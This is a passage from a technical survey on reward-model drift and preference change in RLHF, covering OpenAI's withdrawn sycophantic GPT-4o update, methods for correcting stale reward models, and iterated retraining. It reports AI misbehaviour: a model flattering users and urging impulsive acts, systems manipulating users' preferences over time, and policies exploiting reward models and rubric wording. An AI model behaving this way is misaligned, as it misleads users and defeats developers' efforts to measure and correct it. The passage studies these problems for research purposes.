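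A system that looks only one step ahead would protect Bob, whose first rating is −100, but it wouldn't prevent clickbait, which pleases people at once and disappoints them later. Looking further ahead accounts for that disappointment but also makes slow manipulation worthwhile, so no choice of time horizon removes every bad incentive.

Training over long conversations against a reward model that was fitted only once resembles the initial-reward definition. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for chatbots to final reward, because raters judge answers after reading them, and also to myopic reward. These matches are all approximate. Periodic retraining doesn't reliably solve the problem. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new labels will reflect that preference.

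The analysis relies on toy examples, which prove that each of the eight definitions can fail but don't show how often it would fail in practice. They also don't rule out a ninth definition that works. The more lasting point is that the mathematics can't separate good influence from bad. The example about conspiracy theories could keep the same numbers if it were instead about a good teacher whose reluctant pupil comes to love piano lessons.

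### Replies and later work

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real life. They argue that influence is not bad in itself and is unavoidable, since even asking a question can shape the answer. They propose letting AI influence people within limits. One limit, "inner coherence", penalises an AI for widening the conflict between a person's short-term wants and their goals, identity and values. People should also endorse the changes on reflection, with accurate beliefs and without manipulation.

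This is closer to how people judge teachers and friends, and it would allow the piano lessons. But the proposal is a mathematical sketch with no experiments. The AI would have to infer a person's deeper values from their behaviour and conversation, both of which it can also influence. An AI that had changed someone's values as well as their wants could score well on coherence.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine the opposite danger, an AI that holds people back. In their simulations, each person has an assistant that models the person's past values and pulls them towards that model. Meanwhile, the values that work best in society keep changing. If those values move at a steady speed $v$, and we leave out social influence and random variation, the update rules imply that a person trails behind by

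$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $w$ is how fast people learn from experience, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull and $\lambda$ is how fast it updates its model. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are equal, the assistant doubles the lag. Faster updating shrinks the effect, as does a rule that weakens the pull when someone has fallen far behind.

The model assumes that society's changes are the right ones to follow, so the harm from anchoring partly follows from that assumption. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that anchoring could protect people if society turned against human rights. The weaker pull also depends on knowing how far behind someone is, which a real developer could only estimate. The simulations are a reason to check whether a fixed standard is slowing people down,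 but not a reason to follow every change.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

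Before release, tests on fixed datasets showed no cause for alarm, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the version because of the positive results. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, people's immediate approval, so it was poorly suited to revealing the signal's fault.

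The release finished on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to expert testers, and add an optional early testing phase for some releases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

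The episode shows that a reward signal can be up to date and still make a policy worse. The fresh approval ratings reflected what users liked at the time, and training on them helped produce behaviour that OpenAI's published guidelines discourage. Because several changes went out together, it is unclear from the account how much of the damage came from the ratings.

OpenAI's update is not evidence of long-term preference change, because it was public for only a few days and OpenAI reported no repeated judgements by the same people on the same answers. The company had changed what it rewarded, and users' preferences may not have changed at all.

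### Questions a team can answer from data

Comparing the model's users with non-users can help show whether using the model changed people's preferences. Suppose the share of people choosing an answer with a chatty introduction over one without falls from 60% to 48% among users, and from 60% to 55% among non-users. The extra seven-point drop among users may come from using the model. With 500 independent verdicts from each group on each date, the standard error of that difference is about 4.4 points, so the extra drop could be due to chance. With 2,000, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

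Users and non-users may differ in ways besides their use of AI, so it is better to delay an update for a random group of users and compare them with the users who received it. This also helps where nearly everyone has used AI, since even newcomers to a system may bring standards formed on other systems, as newcomers to Chatbot Arena probably did.

The team can check whether a change in preference lasts by asking the same raters again a few weeks later, in a short session when they are rested. If their old verdicts return, fatigue or novelty is a likely explanation. If the team suspects that the AI caused the change, it can ask again after people have spent some time without using it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised, which suggests that continued use had been sustaining some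 of the polarisation.

To check whether raters endorse a change in their preferences, the team can show a rater the pair of answers again with both of the rater's verdicts, in random order and without dates, and ask which verdict they stand by and why. Hiding the dates matters because people tend to value an option more after choosing it, and may defend whichever verdict they remember giving. The team should also supply any facts the rater lacked, for example that the more confident answer cites a source that doesn't exist.

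Endorsement counts for less if the change appeared only in people who used the model, since Bob would also endorse his new views. In that case the team should keep the earlier standard as a second score and have people who haven't used the model judge the same pairs, given the same facts. If they also reach the new verdict, the case for following the change is much stronger.

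## Correcting a reward model without a new labelled dataset

When an audit shows that a reward model has become inaccurate on the policy's current answers, the direct fix is to label some of those answers and retrain the model. That takes time and money, so researchers have looked for corrections that use what a developer already has: the old labels, the policy's unlabelled answers, and other language models.

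### Importance weighting

The old labels usually include some pairs that the current policy might still write and many that it wouldn't. Importance weighting, a standard statistical method for covariate shift, makes the first group count for more. The developer refits the reward model on all the old labels but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. If $\pi_1$ wrote the labelled answers and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, Ackermann and colleagues give the weight as

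$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}.$$

The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability of the rater's verdict, but both cancel if neither has changed. The method therefore corrects for output shift and assumes that prompts and preferences have stayed the same. With exact weights and unlimited labels, the refitted reward model would be the best possible fit to the current policy's answers, which the original generally isn't.

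Suppose the cooking assistant has two labelled pairs. Real answers have far smaller probabilities than these, but only the ratios matter.

| Pair | Probability of each answer, old policy | Probability of each answer, current policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short recipes | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Two recipes with a page of tips | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The second pair now counts 64 times as much as the first. If the dataset has 100 pairs of the first kind and one of the second, that single pair carries 39% of the total weight, and so would any mistake its rater made. The formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ is a common measure of how many equally weighted labels a weighted set is worth. By this measure, the 101 labels here are worth about six.

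Longer answers make this much worse, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time). If the current policy is 5% more likely to write each of 106 tokens, the whole answer is about 176 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 31,000. At a KL divergence of $D$ nats from the original policy, $N$ labels are worth at most about $N e^{-2D}$ labels. At 5 nats, 278,496 pairs would be worth at most about 13.

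Ackermann and colleagues' error bound for the method reflects the same problem. The bound is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight is ten times as big, about 100 times as many labels are needed to keep the bound the same.

### Ackermann and colleagues' experiments

In principle, the developer should refit the reward model after every update to the policy. That would take far too long, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it only occasionally:

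1. Fit a reward model to labelled pairs from the fine-tuned model.
2. Train the policy against it on 100,000 sampled answers, measuring the KL penalty from the policy at the start of this stage.
3. Calculate each old pair's weight under the new policy.
4. Refit the reward model to the weighted labels.
5. Reset the optimiser and the value function, a network that predicts how well the policy will score on a prompt, and return to step 2.

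They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot instructions. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the gold model. It labelled 278,496 pairs and later judged how often the trained policy's answer beat the dataset's reference answer:

| Task | Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
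| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method beat standard training in every row. The gain was large on summaries but only about three points on the chatbot task. Only the first row averages three runs, and those runs had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, so a three-point gain in a single run could be chance. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a weak baseline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, reached 64.8% in that setting.

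The gain held when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced that gold model and provided both the labels and the final verdicts. Three stages raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a single longer run, the fourth stage raised it from 71.7% to 74.4%, but the fifth added only half a percentage point. Three stages took modestly longer than standard training (653 minutes compared with 549).

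### Whether the weights explain the improvement

To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues compressed the weights in two ways. With $w$ as the original weight, the weight they used was

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The refit gave almost equal weight to all the old labels, because the fraction can't exceed 10 and raising it to the power 0.001 brings nearly every value close to 1. No pair can count more than 1.0023, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still counts about 0.986. In the cooking example, the weights of 0.25 and 16 become 0.9987 and 1.0019, so a 64-fold difference shrinks to 0.3%.

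Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this exponent roughly averages the probability ratio over an answer's tokens. But their chatbot answers have 106 tokens each, so averaging over both answers in a pair would require an exponent of about 0.0047, nearly five times the exponent they used.

The gain from moving the KL reference, mentioned earlier, comes from a comparison of the method's parts that also gives the weights little credit. These are single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries:

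| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Reset the value function and optimiser only | 60.0% |
| Keep the original reward model but move the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the KL penalty produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. Ackermann and colleagues note that ProRL, another 2025 method, moves the reference point in the same way. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but no strength they tried matched the full method.

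Win rates did not consistently rise or fall as the weights became more uneven. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, all without the cap. A consistent trend might be expected if uneven weights were responsible for the rest of the gain. The experiments lack the most informative control, a refit with equal weights. Such a refit could help by itself, because a policy that has learned to exploit one reward model's chance errors would then be scored by a second model with different ones.

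The theory also implies that frequent refits should work best, since each one brings the reward model closer to the current policy, but in the experiments, longer gaps between refits gave better final results and a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause. It restarts at every refit, and its predictions were poor for roughly the first 20,000 samples, which can misdirect the policy's updates. They didn't test this explanation directly, but one way to do so would be to vary the gap in a training algorithm that has no value function, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which instead compares several answers to the same prompt.

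Importance weighting is sound in theory, but these results more strongly support moving the KL reference, which developers can do without refitting anything. Changing the reference lets the policy move further from the labelled answers, so it makes sense only after an audit has found that the reward model is still accurate on the policy's current answers.

Calculating the weights also requires the original policy's probability for every labelled answer. Developers may not have these probabilities if they bought a labelled dataset whose answers came from another company's model.

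### Pseudo-labels from the policy's own answers

Another approach is to label the policy's current answers automatically. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) describe one such method, reward learning on policy (RLP), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a second model groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, its highest-scoring answer is labelled preferred and a random answer from outside the group is labelled rejected. The developer adds these pairs to the human labels, refits the reward model and retrains the policy from its starting point.

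Pseudo-labelling by majority assumes that the most common answer is the better one. That is often reasonable for a question with one correct answer. But if eight of ten recipes give the same unsafe cooking time for chicken, the pseudo-label will favour the unsafe time. The old reward model also picks the winner within the group, so its errors carry over into the new labels.

A variant of RLP uses no pseudo-labels. It treats two answers to the same prompt as two views of the same information, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share. This is a weakness because a reward model has to judge how the answers differ.

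In Lang and colleagues' tests on 805 instructions, human judges preferred the policy's answer to that of an older OpenAI model 55.1% of the time after standard training, 56.5% with the shared-information variant and 57.4% with pseudo-labels. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gains are small relative to that error. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the pseudo-label version, it did worse than standard training in three of four comparisons. They had found no public code to work from, so their reimplementation may partly explain the worse results.

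### Making old and new answers look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains a reward model to ignore whatever distinguishes labelled texts from unlabelled ones. Its method, DIAL, adds a second output, called a critic, that learns to tell the two sets apart. The rest of the network learns features that prevent the critic from doing so, while still predicting the human labels. These features are meant to be the ones people judge by in both sets.

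Reward models trained on English labels averaged about 62% accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. DIAL raised this to 66%, as high as the accuracy of models trained on labels in those languages. With only ten labelled examples of safe and unsafe answers, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. It helped much less when the labels came from short arguments and the test was on long student essays. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on labelled essays.

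Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on the new texts is at most the error on the labelled ones plus a term proportional to the distance between the reward model's representations of the two sets. The proof assumes that one true reward function applies to both sets. They didn't test answers from a policy in training, and the method could remove information the reward model needs in that setting. In the length example, the old and new answers differ only in length, and length alone determines their quality, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish 100 words from 300 couldn't tell which answers were better.

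### Widening the score gaps on new answers

MetaRM starts from an observation about reward models during training: the gaps between their scores for two answers to the same prompt tend to shrink. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, introduced the method, and Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, tested it further. For $k$ answers $s_1, \dots, s_k$ from the current policy, it measures how well the scores separate them:

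$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(\lvert r(x,s_i) - r(x,s_j)\rvert\big).$$

Each MetaRM training step temporarily adjusts the reward model to raise $J$, calculates the usual loss on the old labels with the adjusted model, and uses the gradient of that loss to update the original model. Under Dou and colleagues' approximation, this is another way of reweighting old labels, giving more influence to pairs that also teach the model to separate the new answers.

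Dou and colleagues alternated between refitting the reward model and training a 7-billion-parameter policy. Human judges compared each round's answers with those of the starting model:

| Task | Round 1 wins | Round 2 wins | Round 3 wins | Round 4 wins | Round 5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

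The best round also beat standard training on all three tasks. On summaries, it won 54% of comparisons and lost 27%, and the rest were ties. Choosing the best round after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is, but gains over several rounds with no new labels are still encouraging. The later declines suggest that the old labels eventually stop providing useful information.

The formula uses the absolute gap, so $J$ is the same whichever answer scores higher. MetaRM therefore assumes that a wider gap will favour the answer people prefer. In the length example, the reward model predicts that 38% of people will choose 250 words over 350, when 62% do. Doubling the gap would raise $J$ but lower the prediction to 27%. Narrow gaps may also be correct as the policy approaches its best performance.

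Wang and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes in the old labels. They trained ten reward models on the same data and, for each pair of answers, averaged the difference between the two scores across the models. In about a quarter of the pairs, the answer that the rater had rejected scored higher on average. Reversing the labels on the most suspect pairs improved accuracy on held-out data. This can reduce the effect of rater inconsistency, but it may also erase the views of a consistent minority.

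### Adapting from a few new examples

A reward model could also read a few recent comparisons in its input and adjust its predictions without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies this for raters whose preferences weren't in the training data. Unlike reweighting, this method can respond to a change in preferences because it uses new judgments, though only a few.

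In a simplified model, the approach can provably fail even with unlimited examples. The model averages a person's choices and converts that average to a preference strength with one fixed linear rule. But the average choice levels off as preferences get stronger. Suppose all pairs of answers differ by the same amount in one feature. A true score gap of 1 gives an average choice of 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96. A rule that is right for the first gap estimates the second as 2.1, so it predicts that the person will choose the higher-scoring answer 89% of the time, when the true rate is 98%. With several features, such distortions can also change which answer the model ranks higher.

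Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, since quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences. Their claim that binary comparisons can't support this kind of adaptation is too broad, because their proof covers only a single layer with a restricted form of attention. Ordinary logistic regression can recover the preference strengths in their setup from enough binary choices. Response times could still be useful when there are few examples, and recording them takes no extra effort.

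### Replacing the reward model with a language-model judge

A general-purpose language model can score answers without any training on preference labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, proposed this as a solution to reward models becoming "stale" as the policy changes. The language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. For example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for ratings of 7, 8 and 9 give a score of 7.7. They then rescale the score to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

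Human raters preferred summaries from a policy trained with a judge's live ratings to the starting model's summaries 74% of the time. For helpful answers, the figure was 66%. Raters also preferred the live-rated policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge's labels. Live ratings may have helped by avoiding staleness, but they may also have helped by avoiding the information lost when a reward model is trained to imitate the judge.

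A fine-tuned judge can become stale in the same way as a reward model. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from two written by the same language model. The answers came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the older models' answers was less accurate on the newer models' answers.

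Harder pairs could explain some of that drop. Clearer evidence comes from testing judges on the same new answers. Judges trained on new answers were up to 7.6 points more accurate than those trained on old ones. The correct answers to the problems hadn't changed, so the difference came from a shift in model outputs, not in standards.

Judge models that have not been fine-tuned avoid this mismatch, but their judgments also reflect training data that ends at some date. A developer who learns from an audit that users' preferences have changed since then can at least edit the judge's instructions the same day.

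### Revising rubrics during training

Fixed rubrics become less informative as the policy improves. Some training methods use only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so a criterion that every answer meets contributes nothing. *EvoRubrics* describes the opposite problem early in training, when a demanding rubric gives every answer a low score. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, adds that a static rubric can't adapt when the policy finds new evidence or behaves in new ways.

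*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only the criteria that have stopped distinguishing between answers. A small policy writes eight video scripts for a request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, a larger language model compares the scripts and replaces it with one that targets a way they still differ. The judge then scores the same eight scripts on the new criterion. In one case, every script included the elements the user had asked for, so the new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events.

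They evaluated the trained policies on twelve fixed measures of script quality, scored out of 100:

| Method | Rubric for each request | Rubric shared by each video type |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 71.98 | 72.81 |
| Tian and colleagues' updates | 75.80 | 73.89 |
| An earlier updating method | 70.37 | 71.61 |

The earlier methods, one of them from *DR Tulu*, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. This shows that updating a rubric can do harm, but Tian and colleagues had adapted the methods to a new task, so it doesn't show how well they work in their original uses. Criteria that penalised a flaw seen in the current scripts gave the best results, while criteria that rewarded a desired quality reached only 73.96.

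GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, so the gain could partly reflect that model's biases. However, a small human check supports the gain. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority preferred the updated rubric's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13. About a quarter of the new criteria that reappeared unchanged on the next pass through the data had already stopped distinguishing between scripts.

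A criterion can also distinguish between answers for the wrong reason, because the policy has learned to satisfy its wording without improving the answer. *HarnessRL* (2026) looks for this by comparing answers that meet a suspect criterion with answers that do well on related criteria. It accepts a repair only if the repair lowers the scores of the answers that had exploited the criterion. A rise in reward can't show that the repair worked, since exploiting a criterion also raises reward.

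Stronger judges provide another check. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A constant gap between their scores doesn't matter, but a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to raise the training judge's scores without a matching improvement in its answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a panel of three stronger judges. Neither check can detect an error that all the judges share.

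Language models produce all these updates by reading the policy's answers. The updates can keep a rubric useful as outputs shift, but they add no new information about what people want.

### What the old labels can't show

Importance weighting cannot update judgments that people would no longer make, because the weights depend on the prompt and the two answers but not on which answer was preferred. Pseudo-labels, DIAL and MetaRM carry over the same outdated judgments.

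Reweighting also can't show how good answers are when they are unlike any that people labelled. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the mathematical conditions for importance weighting hold, but no finite set of labels covers every kind of answer. In the length example, putting all the weight on the longest labelled answers would roughly halve the slope of the fitted line, but the slope would be positive, so the reward model would still score a 400-word answer above a 200-word one.

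These corrections are therefore most defensible when an audit shows that people still judge the reference pairs the same way and that current answers still resemble some of the labelled ones. Even then, the developer needs fresh labels on a sample of current answers to check whether the correction worked.

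## Retraining on new labels and deciding what to do with the old ones

A developer who pays for labels on the policy's current answers and then retrains has two generations of labels, reward models and policies. The older generation contains information that was expensive to collect, but it may also reflect judgments people would no longer make.

### The choices in a retraining round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi describe a retraining round step by step in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*:

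1. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt in a new set.
2. Raters pick the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer chooses which labels to use and fits a new reward model to them, starting from the same base model every round.
4. The developer chooses whether to use the new reward model alone or combine it with older ones.
5. The developer chooses where the policy starts, and trains it.

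| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels | Only the newest; all of them pooled; an equal sample from every round, with the total held constant |
| Reward model | Only the newest; the average of all the models' scores; the lowest of their scores; one model whose parameters are the average of theirs |
| Policy's starting point | The original fine-tuned model; the latest policy; a blend of the last starting point and the latest policy |

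Wolf and colleagues compared these options over four rounds, in a simulation modelled on the one by Gao and colleagues. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds, and one ran with four. The KL penalty had a strength of only 0.0001, so moving 200 nats from the starting policy lowered the reward by just 0.02 points. Policies could therefore move much further than most developers would allow.

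In the first round, many policies reached too high a KL divergence, and beyond about 200 nats the gold score fell sharply and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model kept a positive gold score even at high KL, regardless of which labels the reward model was trained on.

### Pooling labels and combining reward models

Pooling all the labels gave the best results, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Training on an equal sample from every round did slightly better than training on the newest labels alone. The same ranking had already appeared in round two.

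Much of this advantage probably comes from the number of labels. By round four, the pooled reward model had trained on 4,000 comparisons and the others on 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so any additional correct label was valuable here. The sampled and newest-only sets are a better test of whether old labels have some special value because they were the same size, and their results differed only slightly. A developer who collects 100,000 labels a round should expect a smaller benefit from pooling.

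Combining reward models was a poor substitute for pooling labels when the models were small. At 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or their parameters did no better overall than using the newest model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both of these score-based methods require running every old reward model on every answer, while averaging the parameters produces a single model to run.

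Taking the lowest score also requires a common scale. If one model's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', its score will always be the lowest and the others will have no effect. And if preferences have changed, an average of old and new reward models will still partly reflect the old preferences.

The previous reward model can also help to locate errors in the current one. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterated RLHF*, reason that if an answer's score fell at the last update, the old model had overrated it and the new one may still do so. In its simplest form, their correction replaces the score with

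$$r_k(x,y) + \lambda\,\big[r_k(x,y) - r_{k-1}(x,y)\big],$$

where $r_k$ is the current reward model, $r_{k-1}$ is the one before it and $\lambda$ sets the strength. They tested a version for comparisons on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Its answers beat those of a conventionally trained policy on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374. This was one training run, with frequent small updates to the reward model instead of full retraining rounds, so the idea is promising but far from established.

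### Where the policy should restart

Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in each round was the most robust choice. Wolf and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues did this in their 2022 RLHF work. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in round two and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Policies that used the same kind of label sample but restarted improved in every round. One cause was that, after long training, a policy gives almost all its probability to a few answers, so it rarely produces a better one for the reward model to reward.

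Blended starting points did better, and their average results improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model. But by round four their results were still worse than those of full restarts, and blending couldn't fix the most badly overoptimised runs.

Ackermann and colleagues improved their results by continuing to train the same policy and moving the KL reference, which seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' findings. Wolf and colleagues' continuing policies did badly even though their penalty was also measured from the newer starting point. The most likely reason is the condition of the policy when the reference moved. Ackermann and colleagues' reward model, trained on 278,496 comparisons, could still guide improvement, while Wolf and colleagues' policies had already exploited a reward model trained on 1,000. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) adds that methods that train the policy directly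 on comparisons can become unstable when developers repeatedly update the reference model, especially if the labels are noisy.

Continuing from the latest policy is reasonable if people still prefer its answers to those of earlier checkpoints. If they don't, training should restart, preferably from a checkpoint saved before the answers got worse.

A full restart repeats all the policy training and gives up any gains that longer optimisation might have brought. It also restores the preferences reflected in the fine-tuning examples. If the cooking assistant's examples all begin with a chatty introduction, the restarted policy's answers will too, and the KL penalty will make that habit harder to train away. After a change in preferences, the developer should edit those examples as well as the labels.

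### Why a restarted policy needs the old labels

A restarted policy begins by writing answers that only the earliest labels cover. In the length example, suppose the first round's labels cover answers of 50 to 150 words and the second round's cover 250 to 350. A reward model that can fit only a straight line learns from the second round's labels that shorter answers are better. If the policy then restarts with 100-word answers, training pushes it towards even shorter ones, and quality falls.

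With equal numbers of labels from both rounds, the best-fitting straight line is flat and gives the policy no guidance. A reward model that can fit a curve finds the peak at 200 words, but only if it is trained on both sets of labels. Pooling therefore works best with a reward model flexible enough to fit both sets.

In a toy simulation, Gauthier and colleagues found that keeping all past samples and enlarging the reward model each helped the policy. The policy searched a ten-dimensional space for a single peak in quality, and the reward model was a small neural network that received five new samples in each of 4,000 rounds. When the network kept only the latest 1, 50 or 500 samples, the policy could still end up far from the peak. It got close when the network kept every sample, or when the network's two layers were enlarged from 32 units to 256, even with only 50 samples. The full history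 eventually held 20,000 samples, so this test can't separate the benefit of keeping old samples from the benefit of having more samples. True quality also never changed, which favours keeping everything.

### Errors that survive several rounds

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that refitting corrects the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy was recently producing, but by then the policy has changed, and further training leads it to produce answers that nobody has labelled yet.

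This cycle of retraining isn't guaranteed to end. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem under which it converges to a reward model that no longer changes. One of the theorem's conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers, and reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet it.

Errors in the labels themselves take longer to remove. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) also pooled labels and restarted the policy each round, with GPT-4.1 as the rater. An unwanted bias that the early labels had favoured did not fade substantially until round five, and there was some loss of answer quality.

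Average scores can hide the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the reward model's scores and the gold scores to the same mean and spread, then compared the two distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The distributions grew more alike early in training, then separated again at high KL. This happened in all four rounds, most rapidly in the first, and the average scores didn't reveal it. A developer with no gold model can have people judge a separate sample of the highest-scoring answers, since training favours those.

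However, a low MMD doesn't prove that a reward model is good, because MMD compares the overall distributions of scores, not the scores given to each answer. If the scores are spread symmetrically, a reward model that reverses the gold model's ranking can have the same distribution and an MMD of zero. In the final round, reward models trained only on the newest labels had a consistently low MMD but produced worse policies than those trained on pooled labels.

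### Giving old labels less weight

A gold model never changes its mind, so none of these results show what to do with labels that people would now reverse. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, simulate raters whose preferences change. They use a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the reward depends on the time $t$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big).$$

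The developer wants the reward at the present time $T$, but most labels are older. Son and colleagues fit a single reward function for the present and multiply each label's loss by a discount that shrinks with age:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i},T) - r(x_i,y_{r,i},T)\big).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Labels from the most recent period count in full, and setting $\gamma$ to 1 would give the ordinary loss.

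A half-life is easier to interpret than a discount factor. A label's weight halves after $\ln 2/(-\ln\gamma)$ periods, so a discount of 0.95 a month gives a half-life of 13.5 months. A label keeps 54% of its original weight after one year, 29% after two and 16% after three. If a developer has collected 5,000 labels a month for three years, the discounted set of 180,000 is equivalent to about 142,000 equally weighted labels, by the measure used for importance weighting. If preferences haven't changed, the discount wastes about a fifth of the data.

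The main alternative is a sliding window, which keeps labels from a recent period at full weight and discards the rest. It is simple, but the developer has to choose the right cut-off, and labels drop from full weight to zero as soon as they pass it.

For a simplified linear model, Son and colleagues derive how the discount should depend on the amount of change:

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{d\,T}}.$$

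Here $B$ is an upper limit on the total change in the reward's parameters, $d$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of periods. Quadrupling $B$ doubles the distance between $\gamma$ and 1, which roughly halves the half-life. Nobody can observe $B$ directly, so the formula is mainly useful for showing that no single discount suits every dataset.

When preferences change, their upper bound on the policy's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, while comparable bounds for stable preferences shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many.

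### How well discounting worked

Son and colleagues trained policies directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model, and measured accuracy using the scores that each policy implies. An ordinary reward model would use the same weighted loss, but they didn't test one.

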